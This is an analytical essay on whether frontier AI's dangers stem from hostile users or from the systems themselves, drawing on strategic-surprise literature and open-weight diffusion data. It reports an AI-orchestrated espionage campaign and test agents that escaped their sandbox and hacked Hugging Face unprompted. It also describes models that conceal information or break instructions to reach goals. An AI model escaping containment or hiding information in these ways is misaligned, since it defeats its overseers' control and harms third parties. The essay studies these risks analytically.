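# Do the dangers of frontier AI come from adversaries' uses or from the systems themselves?

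## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them. These systems write software, summarise research, search the web and operate other programs. Few people who study them doubt that they could do serious harm, but there is disagreement about where the harm would come from. Some researchers and officials worry mainly about people who might use AI against others, such as rival states, armed groups and criminals. Others worry about the systems themselves, which might do damage even when the people using them mean well.

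Two recent break-ins show the difference. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose operators chose the targets and left 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In July 2026 AI agents that another developer, OpenAI, was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

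The 2025 campaign would not have happened without the state group. No such group was behind the 2026 intrusion, but people still contributed to it. ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), pointed out that the testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the models' limits.

### Surprise is one question, harm another

Writers on strategy and writers on AI safety often mean different things when they ask where the danger comes from. Strategists want to know what will catch a government unprepared. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define such a surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The definition does not require that anyone be harmed.

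Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. The release shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers, who could follow the Chinese papers and patents. The episode involved no attack and no malfunction.

The safety question is whether a harm would have occurred if every user had meant well. A wave of AI-written fraud would need hostile users, but it would surprise nobody if every police force had predicted it. Asbestos, which Langan Riekhof and Lin list among their unforeseen consequences, forced governments to adopt major new rules, though no enemy was involved. So knowing whether a harm requires hostile users does not settle whether it was foreseen, and knowing whether it was foreseen does not settle whether it requires hostile users.

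Langan Riekhof and Lin report that the traditional definition of strategic surprise requires an adversary or rival who acts against expectations. In most of the historical cases they reviewed, including Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11th, somebody intended to catch a rival off guard. Because scholars chose the cases under that definition, the cases cannot show that technology is dangerous only in adversaries' hands, though they make it easy to assume that the dangers of AI will come from adversaries too. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not require an adversary for technological surprises, which they say "can occur without human intention or direct involvement at all". The Hoover Institution adds, in its summary of the paper, that many of today's surprises emerge from civilian laboratories and commercial firms, often in the open record.

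### Models, systems and the ways they go wrong

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves with the technology. Its definition includes models that lead in one specialised domain, but most of the dispute concerns frontier AI in a narrower sense that covers only general-purpose models.

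A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web. The distinction matters because the same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous once someone gives it an internet connection and a company's passwords. When people say that "the AI" caused some damage, the fault may lie in the weights or in a permission that somebody granted, and the two require different remedies.

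An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. People may still make some of the decisions, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, where the operators approved the move from scouting to attack.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Its developer therefore can't respond to misuse by banning the accounts involved, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign.

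Misuse occurs when a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. An agent that pursues exactly the goal its user set can still be misaligned, for example if it breaks into someone's server to achieve it.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, uses the term more widely, for any divergence from what developers or users intended. It places cases on a scale. The mild end covers ordinary errors, such as advising someone to walk to the car wash. Further along, a model breaks one instruction to satisfy another, or conceals information because that helps it reach a goal. The far end would be a lasting objective incompatible with human control. The primer's author, Carter Musheno, places the worst known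 cases in the middle. He cautions that many of them come from tests in which researchers deliberately set up a conflict, and adds that no study has demonstrated a lasting hostile objective in a deployed model.

Ordinary errors are better treated separately from misalignment, because correcting an accidental error takes different methods from correcting a strategy the system is pursuing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates them, dividing risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the incentives and relations among actors, without malice or malfunction. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. In both schemes, only one class of risk requires a user with bad intentions.

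### Three views

On the use-centred view, the danger comes mainly from what hostile states, groups and people do with AI. Deliberate harm on a large scale requires someone to pick a target, persist and adapt when defenders respond. People with such motives already exist and have turned airliners and hobby drones into weapons, so expecting them to do the same with AI requires no new assumptions about machines. The evidence for hostile people is overwhelming, but according to CSIS there is still none for AI systems with hostile aims of their own. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) states the view most plainly in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he writes that he is less afraid of AI than of "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". He also believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, but that claim is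 far more contestable and the use-centred view does not depend on it.

The system-centred view is that important dangers come from AI systems themselves and would remain even if no user were hostile. It does not assume that a machine is malicious or conscious. Developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can also reward unwanted ways of getting those results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. A system with such a tendency can do damage during an innocent task, and the possible damage grows with the tools, permissions and time that people give it. The view also does not depend on predictions of human extinction, which Sauvik Das of Carnegie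 Mellon University told ABC News receive media attention out of proportion to their likelihood.

The shared-capability view makes a descriptive claim, that AI is a general capability that spreads to everyone, and a normative claim, that the world should treat it as a common good. The descriptive claim has good support. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Proponents argue that if a lead lasts only months, a state that tries to keep the capability to itself gains little time and gives up cooperation it will need, because accidents and attacks also cross borders. They conclude that the state does better to share the benefits and the means of safety. The World Internet Conference comes close to this view when it calls its own reports a public good for the international community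 and asks for evaluation tools and case studies that more countries can use. But that supports sharing safety work, while the full view treats the capability itself as a common good. A government could well agree to share safety work without agreeing to share the capability.

The shared-capability view addresses who will have AI but leaves open what makes it dangerous, so it is compatible with either of the other two views. Anthropic expects the methods of the espionage campaign to proliferate, which combines diffusion (the spread of a technology and of its effective use) with a worry about hostile users. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those of the models that broke into Hugging Face. This combines diffusion with a worry about the systems themselves, since more laboratories and firms would then run agents that can do the same.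 The view's normative half, that AI should be shared as a common good, is harder to accept for someone who worries mainly about hostile uses, because adversaries would have access to it too. Such a person could still endorse sharing because they think defenders gain more from it than attackers do, but that claim would need separate evidence.

The use-centred and system-centred views are compatible, but they differ on which danger is larger and which deserves attention first. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. By AGI they mean future AI agents with general intelligence. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone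 who wants to do something terrible. They think, however, that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

### Two tests

To judge whether a given harm comes from an adversary's use or from the system itself, one can change one part of the scenario and keep the rest the same. There are two useful ways to do this.

The *user swap* is a test in which the system stays the same and a competent, well-meaning user replaces the hostile one. If the harm remains, the result is positive, meaning that the harm did not require a hostile user.

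In the *tool swap*, we keep the hostile user and replace the AI with the next best tool. The result is positive if the harm shrinks. The size of the reduction is a measure of uplift, the extra success an actor has with an AI system compared with the next best tool. Researchers measure uplift directly in what Bengio and colleagues call uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as the internet without AI.

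The tests can be applied to a man who drives a car into a crowd. A competent, well-meaning driver in the same car on the same street would stop, so the user swap is negative. If the attacker had a knife instead of the car, he would probably injure fewer people, so the tool swap is positive. The car made the attack worse, although there was nothing wrong with it.

Next, suppose a careful driver's brakes fail at a crossing and she hits a pedestrian. The user swap is positive, because she is already a competent, well-meaning user and another driver like her would have done no better. The tool swap does not apply, because there is no hostile user to keep.

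A single event can also pass both tests. Suppose the man with the car meant only to terrify the crowd. He drives at it and brakes at the last moment, but the brakes fail and he hits someone. A good driver braking at the same spot from an ordinary speed would also have hit someone. Without a car, the man could have done little more than shout. Both tests are positive, so arguing over whether the man or the brakes was the "real" cause would be a mistake.

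A little notation shows why the results need not compete. Write H(u, s) for the expected harm when user u has system s. Let h be the hostile user and w the well-meaning one, a the AI system and t the next best tool. The two tests then measure

- user swap: H(w, a)
- tool swap: H(h, a) − H(h, t)

The first quantity concerns a user who is well-meaning throughout, and the second concerns a hostile user. Either can be large while the other is zero, and both can be large, because they are not shares of a single total. Evidence that raises the estimate of one therefore doesn't lower the estimate of the other.

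Both tests depend on a choice that people can make badly. In the tool swap, that choice is the next best tool. If the attacker could just as easily have used a lorry, replacing the car saves nobody. If an open-weight model would have served a hacker almost as well, the uplift from one company's model is small, but the uplift from AI in general may be very large. A company defending its own release will naturally prefer to compare its model with other models, but a government that wants to know how AI has changed the threat needs to compare AI with the tools people would have without it.

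The difficulty with the user swap is deciding what counts as "competent". If the standard is high enough, every accident becomes the user's fault, since a perfect driver would have had the brakes checked that morning. Someone could likewise argue that competent testers would have kept the safeguards on in the Hugging Face incident. A fair standard is the care that skilled people in that position could reasonably take with what they knew at the time.

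Even with a fair standard, a positive user swap does not prove that the machine is defective. Suppose every family on a street buys a heavier car because the neighbours have heavy cars. The drivers are careful and the brakes work, but collisions become deadlier for anyone in a small car. This harm is structural, so it remains after the user swap, and neither better drivers nor better mechanics would remove it.

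## Strategic surprise from technology that everyone has

Military thinkers held a version of the use-centred view long before frontier AI existed. They saw that an army can lose badly to technology it already knows, because its opponent has found a better use for it. If AI follows that pattern, governments should worry more about what their rivals will do with models that everyone has than about what the newest model can do.

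### What makes a surprise strategic

Langan Riekhof and Lin draw four criteria for a strategic surprise from historical cases. The first is who causes it, because a capability can become a strategic concern when a rival acquires it, even if the United States had it first. Second, those surprised must include decision makers who shape policy in the relevant field. Third, the surprise must deeply disrupt at least one domain. Fourth, it must warrant a major response. They acknowledge that this last criterion makes strategic surprise partly discretionary, because policymakers decide how strongly to react.

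The Soviet satellite Sputnik shows how much the reaction can matter. In *"Sputnik-like" Events*, Lehman (2016) points out that experts expected the October 1957 launch and that the satellite had no immediate military use. But the American public expected the United States to be first, and two months later the first American attempt blew up on the launch pad. The crisis that followed helped create NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation's budget rose by 271 percent in a year. Lehman thinks the early damage to the West would have been much smaller if Washington had handled the episode well.

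Langan Riekhof and Lin add six categories of technological surprise, which follow an invention from its discovery to its late side effects. A single case can fall into several categories.

| What people fail to expect | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|
| A revolutionary discovery | Penicillin, discovered in 1928 and in wide medical use from the 1940s |
| The timing of an innovation | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in August 1949 |
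| A novel use | Hobby drones on the battlefields of Ukraine |
| Fast or wide adoption | Facebook, which grew in a decade from a network for students into a global source of news |
| Long-term side effects | The printing press, which eventually overturned power structures across Europe |
| Effects that depend on other developments | The internet, which needed personal computers and smartphones to reach ordinary people |

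*Considering Surprise*, a US National Academies chapter about a 2010 symposium on defence technology, gives a shorter list of sources of surprise, with adversaries in mind: technological breakthroughs, new uses of existing technology, and unexpectedly fast progress to operational use. Participants expected most breakthroughs to take years or decades to become threats, and doubted that adversaries with modest resources could exploit them without a richer patron. But individuals and small groups can put existing technology to new uses, and one of the chapter's examples is a mobile phone that sets off a roadside bomb.

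Zachary Davis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the potential that such people exploit *strategic latency*. The term, as NSI (2019) recorded it at a panel discussion, means the potential of a technology, new or old, to change the balance of power in the world once somebody exploits it. This includes old technologies, so a product can sit in shops for decades and still upset the balance when somebody finds the right use for it. In an earlier article, *Strategic Latency and World Order*, Davis (2011) argued that much of this potential lies dormant, usually until political forces combine to give someone the intention to make a weapon of it.

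### The argument from adaptation

These ideas can be put together as an argument:

1. The technology is open to everyone, so rivals have it too.
2. Access does not settle what effect a technology has. That depends on how people employ it.
3. Outsiders misjudge how rivals will employ it, because they expect rivals to behave as they would themselves.
4. So strategic surprise comes from the way rivals adapt and employ the technology.

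The conclusion is too strong. Even if all three premises are true, a secret weapon or an unintended side effect could still surprise a government. The argument supports the weaker claim that adaptation is the main source of surprise where a technology is already widespread.

Much of the evidence that how a technology is used matters more than who has access to it comes from the Second World War. According to Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), Germany began the war with the more advanced technology but used radar badly. The air force resisted it, the services competed with one another, researchers abandoned work on shorter wavelengths, and nobody developed an effective doctrine for its use. Britain lagged technically but built radar into every part of its air defence. Churchill judged that the British achievement lay in "operational efficiency rather than novelty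 of equipment".

The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter from a study of US Army research, disagrees with Cronin about the equipment. It says the British had the better radar, with greater range and accuracy, and calls the German systems limited and unreliable. If that is right, Britain's advantage came at least partly from faster development, and the case no longer shows that the worse-equipped side won by using its equipment better. Cronin's account is better sourced, however. She cites a history of German radar as well as Churchill (who admittedly had reasons to praise British organisation), while *Technology Surprise* cites no work on the radar sets themselves.

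In Cronin's other case, the US Navy trained its submarine commanders before the war to attack well-defended warships, stay hidden and rely on sonar. During the war, they had to sink fast merchant convoys, which they had to find by periscope. Cronin cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's calculation that sonar directed only 31 of 4,873 known American submarine attacks, or about 0.6 percent. The navy therefore rarely used the method it had practised, though the figure doesn't include success rates and so can't show that sonar was a poor way to attack. In 1942 the navy removed 30 percent of its submarine commanders for cause.

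Both cases support the second premise, but neither provides much evidence about the others. Cronin herself lists radar among the expensive, state-controlled technologies, so it was not available to everyone. The submarine commanders misjudged their own equipment, and a rival's ingenuity played no part in their mistake.

A better example of misjudging a rival is chaff, the strips of metal that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Germany had tested something similar, but stopped the programme for fear that the British would hear of it and respond. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. The Germans understood the device but were surprised that the British went ahead with it. The National Academies committee takes the story from the strategist Michael Handel, who concluded that it is safer to assume the enemy knows as much as you do.

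Consumer drones fit the whole argument much better, because the technology was already public and what changed was how people used it. Manufacturers designed small quadcopters for hobbyists and photographers, and anyone could buy one. In Ukraine, soldiers have used ordinary models such as DJI's Mavic to scout, direct artillery and drop grenades. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this gave small units and non-state groups a precise form of air power and forced armies to rethink their tactics and electronic warfare.

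Tinkering was only part of the work behind the drones. The National Academies committee notes that they also depended on materials, controls and communications that researchers had developed separately, long before the war. The adaptation was quick because this slower work was already done. Watching only the users of a technology therefore misses the research that determines what there is to adapt.

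The third premise, that people project their own habits onto rivals, is the hardest to test. Participants in the 2010 symposium worried that American analysts judged adversaries' intentions by American culture and past trends, and cited the use of airliners as weapons on September 11th as their example. Admiral James Hogg told them that probably few people in the room had ever thought of a passenger jet as a source of technological surprise.

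Hogg's own explanation, however, is poor. He said that Westerners solve problems deductively, by rules, while "Muslims and Asians" reason inductively and without rules as Westerners understand them. This stereotypes several billion people and would not help anyone predict what one government or armed group will do. Langan Riekhof and Lin give more useful advice about red teaming, in which planners play an opponent. They write that it fails when the players lack detailed knowledge of the other side and so have it act as they would themselves.

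Projection is also only one of several causes of surprise. Before September 11th, legal and cultural barriers kept American agencies from sharing what they knew. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Ukraine's resilience then surprised its European allies because, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the allies had failed to account for Ukraine's preparations since 2014. Better cultural understanding would have done little to get American agencies to share information, and deception can fool people who understand their opponent well.

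Davis also points out that access to a technology sometimes has no effect at all. Dozens of countries have nuclear reactors, but Davis counted only nine that had gone on to build a nuclear arsenal. Chemical and biological weapons have also spread less than the ease of making them would suggest. An analyst who assumes that every rival will exploit every opening will therefore raise many false alarms.

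Davis and Nacht (2018), in *Strategic Latency*, similarly think that terrorists will improve gradually with new technology but are unlikely to achieve strategic effects with it, except with nuclear weapons. They wrote before the present generation of AI, so their view cannot settle what AI will do for such groups, but it is a reasonable warning against treating every new tool as a revolution.

### Open innovation and AI

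Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how open AI is. Cronin divides military innovation into *closed* and *open* periods. In closed periods, governments pay for rare, expensive systems, such as nuclear weapons and jet fighters, and restrict access to them through secrecy and security clearances. In open periods, companies sell cheap products to as many people as possible, and buyers can experiment with them without understanding how they work.

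Cronin argues that strategists trained in the closed twentieth century now apply its lessons to an open period. She dates the change to 1993, when the American government deliberately began to open its information technologies to global commercial development. This gave competitors and adversaries as much access as the United States and its allies.

Her preferred comparison is with the late nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel experimented with explosives in a shed behind the family home, Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers worked on their aeroplane in a bicycle workshop. By her account each invention cost less than $1,000, and armies later depended on all three. Dynamite also reached users no government had anticipated. It sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound, and anarchists used it in attacks on every continent except Antarctica. Meanwhile the European powers prepared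 for war without understanding how these civilian inventions would change it, and they learned during the First World War, with terrible losses.

Cronin contrasts the secret Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, with machine learning, where private companies lead the research. She concludes that in an open technological revolution the American military cannot rely on its own inventions. It has to adapt to what others invent and pay close attention to who is using accessible technology. She thinks the next major change in warfare may come from ordinary people using many small things in new ways.

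Frontier AI fits only half of this description. Training a frontier model costs far too much for an individual, and a company can keep its model to itself or refuse customers. In those respects it resembles a closed technology. But once a company releases the model, anyone with a browser may be able to use it, and open-weight models have tended to catch up with closed ones within a year. A government could therefore face both kinds of surprise, from a laboratory that reaches a new capability before outsiders expect it and from users who find a purpose for that capability that the laboratory never considered.

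Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, argues that no country can monopolize the benefits of AI. Companies develop the technology beyond the reach of government controls, and many countries will depend on the same experts, firms and supply chains for their military AI. Any advantage is also likely to provoke countermeasures, and he suggests that Russian and Chinese interest in hypersonic vehicles may be an example. He expects both countries to eventually have their own versions of the surveillance and precision-strike systems that AI makes possible.

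This is an argument against a lasting monopoly, but a temporary lead could still matter. Davis himself expected AI to extend the conventional superiority of the United States and its allies in the near term. A two-year lead would greatly help a country that had to fight a war in that time. States with equal access may also remain unequal in practice, since some organisations absorb new technology far better than others.

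If rivals were the whole problem, Davis's article could have ended there. Yet a good part of his list of possible strategic surprises requires no ingenuity from an enemy:

- Bad data, which can arise naturally as well as through sabotage, could lead a system to strike the wrong target.
- AI systems could make ordinary mistakes too often for decisions on which peace depends.
- Systems that different agencies and countries built separately could interact in ways that nobody predicted.
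- AI could combine with other new technologies, such as quantum computing, and produce confused instructions.
- Fast systems could leave no time for diplomacy, even if they worked perfectly.

Davis illustrates the last of these with the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 October 1962, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except direct military action. Diplomacy resolved the crisis about ten days later. If a faster system had put pressure on Kennedy to decide on the first day, the outcome might have been different.

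Most of these dangers would remain if the user were swapped for a careful officer with good intentions, who could still rely on a system that mistook a school bus for a missile launcher. But the rival also matters, because a mistaken strike, tragic anywhere, may start a war between two nuclear powers if the other side retaliates. In 2019 these dangers were possibilities, and they concerned military systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did damage that no one had requested, outside any military setting.

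### Surprises that adaptation does not explain

The Soviet bomb of 1949 fits the argument from adaptation poorly. It came at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, and it helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. American analysts had misjudged when Moscow would have a bomb, not what it would do with one, so this was a surprise of acquisition and timing.

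A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the first premise excludes the bomb, which was never open to everyone. But this narrows the argument's scope considerably, because the premise also excludes other secret technologies, such as the Bombe, the machine that helped Britain read German messages, and the stealth aircraft that the United States developed from the 1970s. This is a serious gap for AI, since a company may have a model for months before anyone outside knows what it can do.

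The civilian origin of many recent surprises raises a different problem. The Hoover Institution counts four of the five domains most exposed to the next disruption as civilian. Civilian origin alone does not weaken the argument, since soldiers turned the quadcopter into a surprise even though it came from a commercial firm.

The argument works poorly for surprises that no one intended. In poor countries, for example, the smartphone gave women a form of identification and opened banking to people who had never had it, which upset long-standing customs. Calling this "adaptation" because people found new uses for the phone would stretch the word and reduce the argument to the claim that technology surprises us through what people do with it. That claim gives a government no special reason to watch its adversaries. The argument is useful when it is limited to rivals, but it then leaves out a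 large share of the surprises that Langan Riekhof and Lin describe.

### What kind of surprise was DeepSeek R1?

DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model whose release in January 2025 shocked American policymakers, is the best recent AI test case. Langan Riekhof and Lin class it with Sputnik as a surprise that came from unexpected behaviour. In both cases, experts were much less surprised than politicians.

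American export controls had limited China's access to the most advanced chips, so Chinese engineers turned to what Langan Riekhof and Lin call hardware-aware software, which is tailored closely to the particular chips it runs on. The technique was decades old but had become less common because computing power kept getting cheaper, and buying a faster chip was easier than writing a cleverer program. Outside observers assumed that better performance always required better hardware, so they underestimated what China could do without it.

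This supports the third premise fairly well, since the observers judged Chinese engineers by the habits of people who had plenty of chips. The first premise fits less well. The best chips were not available to everyone, and the engineers adapted because of that restriction. The second premise hardly applies, because Washington was shocked that a Chinese company had such a model at all, not by any hostile use of it.

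R1 was therefore a surprise of capability and timing, like the Soviet bomb, though it resulted from adaptation. Chinese engineers had found a new way to build a technology, whereas the soldiers in Ukraine had found a new way to use one. That makes R1 a poor example for arguing that the danger of AI lies in how adversaries use it.

It is also doubtful that R1 had a "perpetrator" in the usual sense. Langan Riekhof and Lin name China in a list that runs from Pearl Harbor to the Hamas attack of October 7th, but offer no evidence that DeepSeek meant to take anyone by surprise. The Hoover Institution notes that the signs had been public for months, which makes a deliberate surprise less likely.

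Langan Riekhof and Lin give two explanations for the shock. One is the failure to imagine that Chinese engineers would take another route. The other is that officials rarely talked to the researchers in universities and industry who had a more accurate picture. If lack of contact was the main cause, Washington needed to consult computer scientists, not develop a deeper theory of Chinese thinking.

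### Why AI will not abolish surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using AI to anticipate surprises. It can generate scenarios, run war games repeatedly and search the results for common risks, in minutes instead of weeks. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, accepts that AI will help with planning and short-term forecasts, but argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2025) that it will not eliminate strategic surprise.

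Brenner's first reason, in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), is that the necessary information is often missing, secret or false. His example is Cuba in 1962, when the United States stopped its U-2 spy flights over the island for 38 days because of a political disagreement. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Artificial training data would not fix this, because it imitates the statistics of the past. Adversaries can also use AI to produce false information on a large scale.

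People who have already made up their minds may dismiss even good information. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not dare to cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. An AI system could have written that scenario in minutes, but the officers could still have refused to play it.

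Brenner also cites what he calls Handel's paradox, after the Michael Handel who wrote about chaff. The riskier an attack looks, the less likely the defender thinks it is, which makes it less risky for the attacker. An AI system can take the paradox into account but cannot remove it. Different government agencies will also have different systems that give conflicting answers, and Brenner argues that surprise would become more likely if the systems all agreed.

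These points are persuasive against treating AI as an oracle, but they do not show that it would do worse than the people who do the job now. The analysts who got Cuba wrong and the officers who erred in 1941 were human. A system that prevented one surprise in five would be well worth having, and Brenner's argument does not rule one out.

His last point is harder to answer. He argues that the future is not fixed, so even perfect reasoning about the present would leave several outcomes open. Weather forecasters face this problem too, but a rival government, unlike the weather, can change its plans in response to precautions. If a forecast leads one country to defend its ports, a rival can notice the new defences, with AI's help, and attack something else.

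## AI as a capability that spreads and is shared

Like strategists who worry about inventive adversaries, proponents of the shared-capability view assume that AI spreads to everyone, but they draw the friendlier conclusion that the world should treat it as a common good. Neither claim implies the other. Computer viruses spread everywhere although almost nobody wants them to, and insulin doesn't reach many people who should have it.

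### Is AI a public good?

Supporters of the normative claim often call AI a public good. Economists use the term for something non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (there is no practical way to keep people from using it). The textbook example is a lighthouse's light, which guides every passing ship whether or not the ship's owner has paid. The term doesn't imply approval, since a recipe for nerve gas on a public website would also be a public good.

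Frontier AI consists of several things, and they give different results:

| Part of frontier AI | Non-rival? | Non-excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Yes, after publication |
| Open weights | Yes, because copying a file costs almost nothing | Yes in practice, after release |
| Paid access to a model | Partly, because every request occupies chips | No, the company can refuse or ban customers |
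| Restricted models | Partly, for the same reason | No, the company admits only approved users |
| Computing power | No | No |

Published methods come closest to being a public good like a lighthouse, although a paper rarely contains everything its authors know. Open weights also qualify. Some developers attach licences that restrict use, but a licence won't stop a criminal who has the file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to control access or withdraw the model. Paid access is more like a toll road, because the provider can refuse customers and heavy use slows the service for everyone. Computing power is an ordinary private good, like oil.

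A poor country that downloads open weights for free must still pay for the chips and electricity to run them. It is also circular to argue that a company should release its model because AI is a public good, since weights become non-excludable only when somebody releases them.

### Who wants AI to be shared

The Chinese government has argued that AI should be shared. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo that AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity. The government repeated the phrase in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which it published at a conference in Shanghai that July. The plan supports open-source communities and help for developing countries with infrastructure and skills. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

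The words "can be" make the claim an aspiration, which avoids the circularity. China also has an interest in the claim, because American export controls restrict its supply of chips and Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. The claim could still be right, but Chinese companies apply it selectively. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface that Alibaba controls.

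Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave an American version of the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that open release spreads the benefits of AI, keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and makes systems safer because more people can examine them. He also thought that keeping a model's weights closed would do little to stop hostile states, since their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. Meta has not always released its own models openly, and Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, without downloadable weights.

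According to AISI, users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change without warning. A hospital, for example, could use one without sending patient records to a foreign company. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. These are good reasons to release many models, but they do not show that developers should release every model, whatever it can do.

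### How fast AI spreads

The descriptive claim is easier to test, because researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The difference in score averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

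The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. The true lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

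The figures also don't show the gap steadily closing. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the choice of tasks and method. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, such comparisons also use simple, standard setups instead of the programming tools in which companies train their models.

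For cyberattacks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

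AISI also gave the models a simulated company network to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, though AISI gives these results less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

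The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A month later, CAISI and the UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

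But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models finished it six and seven times. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures may not care much about the average. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and real ones would probably notice some of the failures.

By October 2026 Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the model's score on Epoch AI's cyber index matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not mean that the gap widened after July, and half a year is a reasonable summary of both estimates.

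People without a data centre have to wait longer for a given capability, but perhaps not much longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The claim that AI capability spreads is therefore largely correct for any given level of capability, but not for the frontier itself, which has advanced by the time others reach that level.

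### What a lag of months amounts to

A lag in months means little without the speed of progress. Suppose that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in 2026. The length of a task here is the time a human expert would need for it. If L is the lag and D the doubling time, the leading closed model can complete tasks that are longer than those of the best open-weight model by a factor of

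2^(L/D)

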